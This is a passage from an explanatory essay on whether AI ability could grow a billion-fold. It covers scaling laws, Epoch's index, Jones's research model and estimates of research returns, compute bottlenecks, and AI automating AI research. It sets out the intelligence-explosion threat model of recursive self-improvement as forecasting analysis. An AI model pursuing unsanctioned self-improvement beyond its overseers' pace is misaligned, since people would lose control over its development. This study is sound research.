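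| One more unit for each doubling, starting from 1 | a billion doublings | a billion years |

The first three rows are power laws. Under a power law, exponential growth in computing power still produces exponential growth in ability, though ability may grow much more slowly. Ability grows linearly only in the last row, where it depends on the logarithm of computing power. So the objection can justify a wait of a billion years only if returns are logarithmic, not just diminishing.

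### What scaling laws measure

Researchers have studied the effect of computing power most closely for a language model's loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next, and zero if the model is always certain and right.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss followed a simple formula:

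L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used for training, and C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. A billion times more computing power therefore divides the loss by (10⁹)^0.05, which is about 2.8.

For a language model trained with AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, the formula gives a loss of 3.44. The model would be as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. With Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the loss is 1.22, which is like choosing among 3.4 tokens. This example extends the formula far beyond the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, and they expected the loss to level off eventually.

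It has to level off because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore gives the law with a minimum loss:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that remains however much computing power a developer uses. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and α determines how fast it falls as computing power increases. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out L∞ can make the exponent appear less than half its true size. The exponent of 0.05 applies to the total loss. If the exponent for the reducible loss were 0.15, for example, a billion times more computing power would cut that loss about 22-fold. Such exponents come from fits to particular experiments, so they don't necessarily hold in general.

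Even a 22-fold improvement is tiny compared with a billion-fold increase in computing power. Ord told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. An exponent of 0.05 gives the same figure, since 2²⁰ is about a million. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) contrasts these poor returns with the remarkable progress developers have made by building larger systems.

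### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are a poor measure of intelligence. Completing a common phrase counts as much as choosing the decisive step in a proof. A model could become much better at proofs while its average loss hardly changed.

Small improvements also add up over a long task. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises Ord's model of AI agents, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Suppose an agent completes a long task in 0.1% of attempts. Reducing its failure rate per minute by a factor of 2.8 would raise its success rate to about 8%, and reducing it by a factor of 22 would raise its success rate to 73%.

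This example assumes that the failure rate falls as fast as the loss, which no scaling law guarantees. But it shows how a system can go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding without anything improving by a factor of a billion.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Scaling laws for loss say nothing directly about practical results. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. In each one, multiplying the computing power by ten went with a roughly constant gain:

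| Field | Gain for ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| BP's search for offshore oil | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

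Chess illustrates Bengio's exponential wall and shows why progress can take so much computing power. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and each extra move multiplies the number of positions it has to consider. With ten choices at every turn, it has to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead.

The five results aren't equally reliable. The protein figure rests on only five systems, because few researchers reported how much computing power they had used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues dropped three of the four companies they had planned to study because the data were sparse or implausible. They also adjusted BP's results to account for the easiest wells already being gone.

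Computing power and software improved over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to computing power may have come from better software. Thompson and colleagues argued that computing power does cause improvement, because engineers test this directly. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a calculation for longer and see whether the forecast improves. For chess, Deep Blue's developers had separately estimated a gain of about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, which is close to the figure of 242.

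These trends can't all continue through another billion-fold increase in computing power. Nine more tenfold increases would remove about 3°F of forecasting error, which was the entire error in 2017. BP would go from no successful wells to only successful wells after little more than two tenfold increases. A measure with a maximum can't keep rising steadily, so its levelling off doesn't show whether the underlying ability has stopped growing.

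Elo has no such maximum. A billion times more computing power would add about 2,200 points, which would multiply the odds of winning by about 280,000. Measured by these odds, chess strength follows a power law in computing power, with an exponent of about 0.6.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) used these findings to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his five objections is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He pointed out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, and found it implausible that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

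He put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees, asking them to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially and explain why growth in that measure would make machines proportionally better at designing AI or give them extraordinary powers.

This is a good argument against treating transistors as units of intelligence. But Thorstad also claimed that if intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence grows as the logarithm of computing power, but not for every relationship with diminishing returns. If intelligence grew as the square root of computing power, it would still double every two years when computing power doubled every year.

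His first demand also looks easier to meet than it did in 2022. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, although they measure the length of tasks rather than intelligence in general. His second demand is harder to meet, because a system that can work on its own for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at inventing better AI.

Another version of the argument uses IQ. As developers increase computing power, an AI's success rate on a typical test stays near zero, then rises, then levels off near 100%. The curve is fairly regular when computing power is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and people's chances of answering an IQ question follow a similar curve as IQ rises. This suggests that IQ corresponds to the logarithm of computing power. One rough guess is that ten times more computing power adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. A billion times more would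 then add about 450 points.

That number is hard to interpret because an IQ score is a rank within a population, and nobody could rank at 550. The regular curves may also reflect how people design tests. They rarely publish a test that every current system passes, and they often choose questions that systems will gradually learn to answer.

The argument is right that larger models need more training data as well as more computing power, which is easy to overlook. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) follows a common rule of using about 20 tokens of data for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Under that rule, a model trained with a billion times more computing power would need about 32,000 times more data. Developers can generate new problems in mathematics and programming and check the answers automatically, but useful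 data in other subjects may require experiments.

### What Epoch's index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale of AI ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Few models had taken all the tests, but enough had taken several for the researchers to work out how the tests compare in difficulty. The central formula is:

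score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one ability and each test has one difficulty. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The number s describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. A computer program finds the abilities, difficulties and values of s that best reproduce the actual scores.

The zero and unit of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary, as in item response theory. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score of 300 wouldn't mean twice the ability of GPT-5.

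The index stood at about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 it has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. Meanwhile, developers multiplied their computing power every year and used it more efficiently. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows about thirtyfold, and each thirtyfold increase adds roughly the same number of points.

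Under the index's formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, just as each Elo point does for the odds of winning a game. The method doesn't force ability to follow a straight line over time, but a straight line on the index, which looks like clear evidence of logarithmic returns, also means that the odds of success grow exponentially.

The line also hasn't always had the same slope. Ho and colleagues found that progress almost doubled in speed after April 2024. Their detection method gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so that result needs other evidence to support it. METR's time horizons show a similar change. The index also depends on which tests researchers choose, and maths and reasoning probably count for too much.

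Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of computing power alone by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models. On their original scale, before Epoch AI converted it to points, ability rises by 0.168 times the increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. A billion times more training compute adds about 3.5 units, or roughly 80 points on Epoch's index, which is a little more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

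They also compared abilities with METR's results and found that each extra unit of ability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. A billion times more computing power would then make the horizon about 380,000 times longer. Estimates of the effect of computing power differed across the three generations of models, and the multiple would be about 10,000 with the lowest estimate and 4 million with the highest. All these figures assume that the relationship holds far beyond the models in the study.

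### Which replies work?

One reply to the objection is that we can choose the scale on which we measure output. This works for chess strength, measured by the odds of winning, and for time horizons, measured by the length of a task. Both are ratio scales on which exponential growth in computing power produces exponential improvement. But the reply doesn't work for quality, because nobody has shown that either measure is the natural unit of intelligence.

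Another reply is that a small gain in skill can have large effects. A slightly better medical researcher might find a cure that everyone else missed. This is a good reason to expect AI to matter long before it is a billion times as intelligent as a human, but the effect of a discovery isn't a measure of the intelligence behind it.

A billion times more computing power could also run a billion times as many copies of the same system, even if the returns to training didn't improve. The gain in speed is less certain. Language models produce tokens one after another, so adding chips speeds them up less than making each chip faster does.

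Developers can't get the full gain in both the number of copies and their quality, though. If they use a billion times more computing power to train a better model, at 20 training tokens per parameter, the model will have about 32,000 times as many parameters and need about 32,000 times as much computing power to process each token. A billion times the hardware would then run only about 32,000 times as many copies.

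Better software makes effective compute grow faster, which shortens every estimate. But if ability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, steady software progress adds only the same amount of ability each year. Software could add more only by changing how ability depends on compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that better methods might do this by making each increase in computing power more valuable, but they didn't have enough data to test it.

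With existing methods, a billion times more computing power would give very different results depending on the measure:

| Measure | Result of a billion times more computing power |
|---|---|
| Copies of the same system | a billion times as many |
| Time horizon | about 380,000 times as long |
| Odds of winning at chess | about 280,000 times as high |
| Elo rating in chess | about 2,200 points higher |
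| Epoch's index | about 80 points higher |
| A language model's total loss | about 2.8 times lower |

### The cost of hard tasks

Even the number of copies can overstate the gain, because an AI system may need much more computing power to solve hard problems than easy ones. Ord (2025) argued in *How well does RL scale?* that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, and concluded that progress would depend more on letting models think for longer. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of this extra thinking recurs each time the model is used.

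In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gave the example of an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, which used a huge amount of computing power to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve. He thought a person would solve it for less than $5. If a harder class of problem takes a million times more thinking, a billion times the hardware can handle only a thousand times as many of those problems at once as the original hardware could handle of the easier ones.

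Once an AI has reached a given standard, the cost of reaching it again can fall quickly, even while the cost of reaching the next standard rises. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on the puzzle test that made o3 famous, at $0.52 a task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

A chart of time horizons alone doesn't show whether AI's cost for a task rises faster or more slowly than the task's length. If the cost rises more slowly, AI becomes cheaper compared with human workers as horizons grow. If it rises faster, AI may be able to do the longest tasks, but people could do them for less.

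### When the straight line is right

If ability depends on the logarithm of computing power, and computing power grows exponentially, ability grows linearly, by about the same amount each year. Epoch's index has roughly followed that pattern since 2024.

The index can't be used to work out how long a billion-fold rise in intelligence would take. At a gain of 15 points a year, going from GPT-5's 150 points to 150 billion would take ten billion years. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 and the best models gain about 0.55 a year, so the same calculation gives about five billion years. The answers differ because the two scales have different zeros, and neither zero means "no intelligence". If the index kept rising at the same rate and its link with METR's results continued to hold, time horizons would grow a billion-fold in a little over ten years.

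## Would AI that does AI research speed up the climb?

The growth rates measured so far come from years when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, every improvement in AI also improves the researchers, and the old rates may no longer apply.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He described the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make" and expected it to be built by 2000.

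I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument leaves out how much better each machine is than the last and how long each one takes to build. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the reasoning as numbered premises. The premise he identified as crucial, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

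If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 218th successor is a billion times as intelligent as the first system. But Chalmers also considered diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement then never exceeds about 21%.

The thesis would also fail if intelligence had a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems weren't better designers. And it depends on how intelligence is measured, because an argument that works for one measure may fail for its logarithm. Chalmers therefore offered a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of the same ability. If programming ability explodes, any ability that correlates with it will rise too, which might include reasoning but not wisdom.

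In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much more intelligent a system becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not appeared after a delay, the same surplus would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds.

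Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain requires exponentially more work, and millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually.
- In an "intelligence explosion", AI improves its own software and quickly leaves people behind.

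To support the idea of an explosion, he argued that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was very oversimplified. Human evolution is also a poor guide to engineering. In his paper, he mainly called on others to work out the returns, and economists have since tried.

### Jones's equation

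Most of these attempts start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. Here it means the efficiency of AI software, with a value of 1 when AI first takes over the research.
- dA/dt is how fast A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
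- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage by which the same researchers can improve it in a year.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

With a fixed number of human researchers, L doesn't change, and the growth exponent p is 1 − β. If β = 1, then p = 0 and growth is linear. So the billion-year calculation is reasonable for a constant research staff working on a problem that gets harder in proportion to the progress already made.

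Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is therefore C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Handing the research to AI raises the growth exponent by λ, to p = 1 + λ − β. If λ = 1 and β = 1, p rises from 0 to 1, and growth goes from linear to exponential.

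Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress accelerates, causing a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

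*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two copies need three papers for the next doubling, which they finish in a month and a half. Later doublings keep getting shorter, and thirty doublings would take just under eight months in total.

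If each doubling instead requires three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and thirty would take about 64,000 years. Research gets harder in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so each doubling takes longer than the last only if the number of papers required more than doubles.

### From r to a number of years

Suppose that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes four months. The time for a billion-fold rise then depends only on r:

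| r | p | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | twice as long | 330 million years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 310 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 0.72 times as long | 14 months |

At r = 0.5, growth is linear even though AI does all the research. Each doubling of efficiency requires four times as much cumulative effort as the last, so it takes twice as long despite the growing workforce.

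These times are only an illustration, because r wouldn't stay constant over thirty doublings. They also assume λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, the wait would be about five years at r = 1.2 and 45 years at r = 0.8. The billion here is a multiple of software efficiency, which is how much AI labour the same computers can supply.

Progress could also be fast for a while even if r is below 1, because AI would greatly enlarge the workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large that workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading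 companies employ.

This calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a person's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

They also work through a case in which r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. But a billion-fold rise would take more than 1,700 years, so a year of rapid progress wouldn't show that one was close.

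### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the history of human research by dividing the rate at which software improved by the rate at which research effort grew. In a rough example covering algorithms of all kinds, the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by around 7% a year, giving an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson, who give this example, advise particular caution about the estimate.

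More careful estimates fit Jones's equation to data from a single field. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this in 2024 and found an r of 0.83 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson list other early estimates from Epoch AI: 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The estimates varied a lot between fields, and chess, the best-known case of steady progress, was on the slow side.

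In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each area. The 90% intervals were wide, and only the one for language models was entirely above 1.

The table shows the main estimates, with the time each central value would imply in the worked example:

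| Who estimated r | Field | Central value | Range | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 150 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5.6 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 14 months |

Most of the central values imply a wait of a few years, but the ranges are wide enough to include almost any wait. It would be about 25 billion years if r were 0.45 and less than one year if r were 2.52.

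Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. By the same calculation, thirty doublings take about 19 months, because the last 21 add less than two months.

A λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. With the same r but λ = 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, so the conclusion changes less than one might expect.

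### Why the estimates could be wrong

The most serious problem with these estimates is that computing power grew throughout the years they cover. That growth let researchers run larger experiments, and some inventions helped only because models were getting bigger. If AI had to make progress on fixed hardware, returns might be much lower.

One study that Tadepalli cites shows how large this effect might be. It accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. The remaining factor is only 2.6 over 11 years. Dividing the yearly growth rate this implies by the recent growth rate of staff at AI companies gives an r of about 0.1, at which progress would be much slower than linear.

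Other omissions push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and instructions. Eth and Davidson think that counting these might double r, and that counting entirely new abilities might double it again. Chan and colleagues add that a crowd of mediocre researchers may never replace a brilliant one, in which case counting copies understates the benefit of better AI.

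Eth and Davidson's best guess was that r is between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. In the worked example, if r is 0.5, AI improves at a constant rate and the climb takes 330 million years. If r is 2, the climb takes about 14 months.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize" and argue for experiments. Counting authors, for instance, leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas AI researchers borrowed. Economists have also tested these models mainly on technologies that improved by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the models hold when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

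### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. AI can improve in two ways. Efficiency is how much work it does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

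If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for the tasks that still need people. Even unlimited AI labour can then raise research output only to a ceiling:

output ÷ output of people alone = (1 ÷ human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks could raise output to at most about six times what people produce alone, and automating 90% could raise it to at most about 370 times. If tasks couldn't make up for one another at all, the limits would be two times and ten times.

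If only capability improves, AI can attempt more tasks, but the same computers have to divide their time among them.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns from two growth rates. The efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks doubled about 1.33 times a year, and the staff of leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that ratio, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the factor of 2 that sustained growth requires.

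For capability, he uses METR's time horizons:

1. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled every 131 days. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power.
2. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
3. As the human-only share shrinks, the ceiling rises. Each doubling of research effort raises it about 11-fold, or by 3.45 doublings.

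Capability returns are therefore 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This suggests that capability is improving fast enough and that efficiency is more likely to limit progress.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1, producing an explosion. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. Uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

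Sorting outcomes by whether an explosion happens can also make small differences look large. In the typical simulation, the lower of the two returns was 0.99, just below the level needed for an explosion. Using 0.99 as r in the worked example gives a wait of about 11 years for a billion-fold rise, compared with 5.6 years at 1.07. Both waits are far shorter than a billion years.

### What if experiments need more computers?

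Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, millions of AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how easily research labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to employees' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more computing per employee, labour and computing are probably good substitutes.

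Their answer depended on what they counted. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so when computing became 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing fairly easily, and an explosion requires only that r is also above 1.

Whitfill and Wu also counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing became cheaper. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, which they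 consider fairly implausible.

Neither result is strong evidence. Both are based on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Both also rely on the assumption, taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The second result is especially sensitive to that assumption, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments.

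In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one standard economic formula limits the speedup in software progress to about 30-fold, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. If that limit applied to the worked example at r = 1, growth would become linear again once research reached 30 times its starting speed, and a billion-fold rise would take about 16 million years instead of ten years.

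But that calculation assumes that computing power stays fixed for millions of years. If the cap rose in proportion to computing power, and computing power doubled every year, the wait would be about 23 years. There is also reason to doubt that the cap is so low, because the amount of computing power per researcher has already changed by orders of magnitude, and progress hasn't stopped for lack of computing power or researchers.

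Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the problem. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. But this doesn't help if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because the same algorithms also let companies train larger models. AI doing the research could also choose experiments more carefully, check them for bugs before running them, and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

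Small experiments may be enough if they predict what happens in large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in the computing power each experiment needs doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. A thousandfold reduction allows a thousand times as many experiments once, and then the same limit applies. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

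### Stubborn tasks, data and training time

Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. Chan and colleagues cite a model of both software and hardware research in which automation can still cause an explosion if it happens fast enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

Tadepalli's high estimate for capability returns is too uncertain to settle this. He estimated how much research consists of long tasks from 96 tasks that METR had timed people on, only 15 of which took more than four hours. When he included all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automated about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. Capability returns would then be about 1.4, still above 1 but much closer to it. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while the work left to people may have neither.

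Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. A shortage may slow AI research less than fields such as biology, because an AI system can change code, run it and learn from the result. AI could therefore improve quickly at making better AI while its other abilities lagged.

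Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how short the generation time can be. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. Developers can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

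Even a fixed training time wouldn't necessarily mean a long wait. If every three-month run brought a 30-fold gain, seven runs would be enough for a billion-fold rise. But the gains would have to stay that large as research got harder, so the outcome again depends on the returns to research.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence, which they describe as preliminary and mixed. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. The paper's 22 authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. Their agreement is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't make the estimates of r more precise.

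### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies already use their systems heavily in research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in nearly all parts of the company, including training and evaluating new models.

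The 26% is more informative than the 80%, because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic divided its work into 378 types of task, rated how far AI had automated each, and gave more weight to those that took more staff time. But it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

Even if the figure is right, it implies a modest acceleration. Suppose AI does 26% of the work at no cost and people do the rest. Tadepalli's formula then limits research to about 2.2 times its productivity without AI. The limit is 1.35 times if doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. The speed at which AI's share has changed is more striking than its level. If the share rose to 90%, the first limit would be about 370 times and the second ten times.

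OpenAI's agents have also become much better at long research tasks, but Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers at the company can solve in hours or days.

In 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI could keep accelerating progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside resources. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the gains from automation hadn't reached that threshold, but those from newer systems were probably getting close.

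Naam found that OpenAI's agents are becoming reliable more slowly than forecast, which is a reason for caution about "close". If researchers have to check and repair even short pieces of work, AI may save them much less time than you would expect from its best results.

Naam's comparison doesn't rule out stronger feedback later, because feedback has little visible effect while people still do most of the work. Faster progress wouldn't prove that the feedback had become self-sustaining either, since the leading companies have also been adding staff and computing power, which would speed up research even if AI contributed nothing.

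## What could stop the growth before a factor of a billion?

Feedback from AI research could make growth much faster, but it can't make growth last forever. If the world's electricity use doubled every year, it would pass the entire output of the Sun in 47 years. Expanding into space would only postpone the limit. Even if a civilization spread at the speed of light, the matter and energy within its reach would grow no faster than the cube of the time it had been travelling, and repeated doubling would eventually outpace that. Any quantity that needs some minimum of matter or energy per unit must therefore stop growing exponentially at some point. That could happen before it has grown by a factor of a billion or long after.

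### Why an S-curve hides its ceiling

The simplest equation for growth that levels off is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is half what it was at the start, and as A approaches K, growth stops. The table compares two quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year:

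| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the difference is only 3%, and measurements of AI ability are far too imprecise to detect it. Yet the quantity with a ceiling will never pass 1,000, while the other will pass a billion 25 years later. A higher ceiling is even harder to detect. A ceiling of ten billion would slow growth by only one part in ten million when ability was a thousand times human level.

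How far the ceiling lies above a billion makes little difference to the time needed to reach a billion. Pure doubling takes 30 years. The logistic equation takes 31 years with a ceiling of two billion and less than 37 with a ceiling only 1% above the target, but it never reaches the target if the ceiling is 1% below it.

Jones's equation has no ceiling. Ideas become harder to find but never run out, so progress may slow but never stop. Ord considers this a by-product of using power laws, and he adds a braking term that is negligible at first but eventually cancels the growth. Growth might stop because there are no more possible improvements. It might also stop because the system has become too large and complicated to manage, even if much better systems are still possible.

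### Where might the ceiling be?

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.
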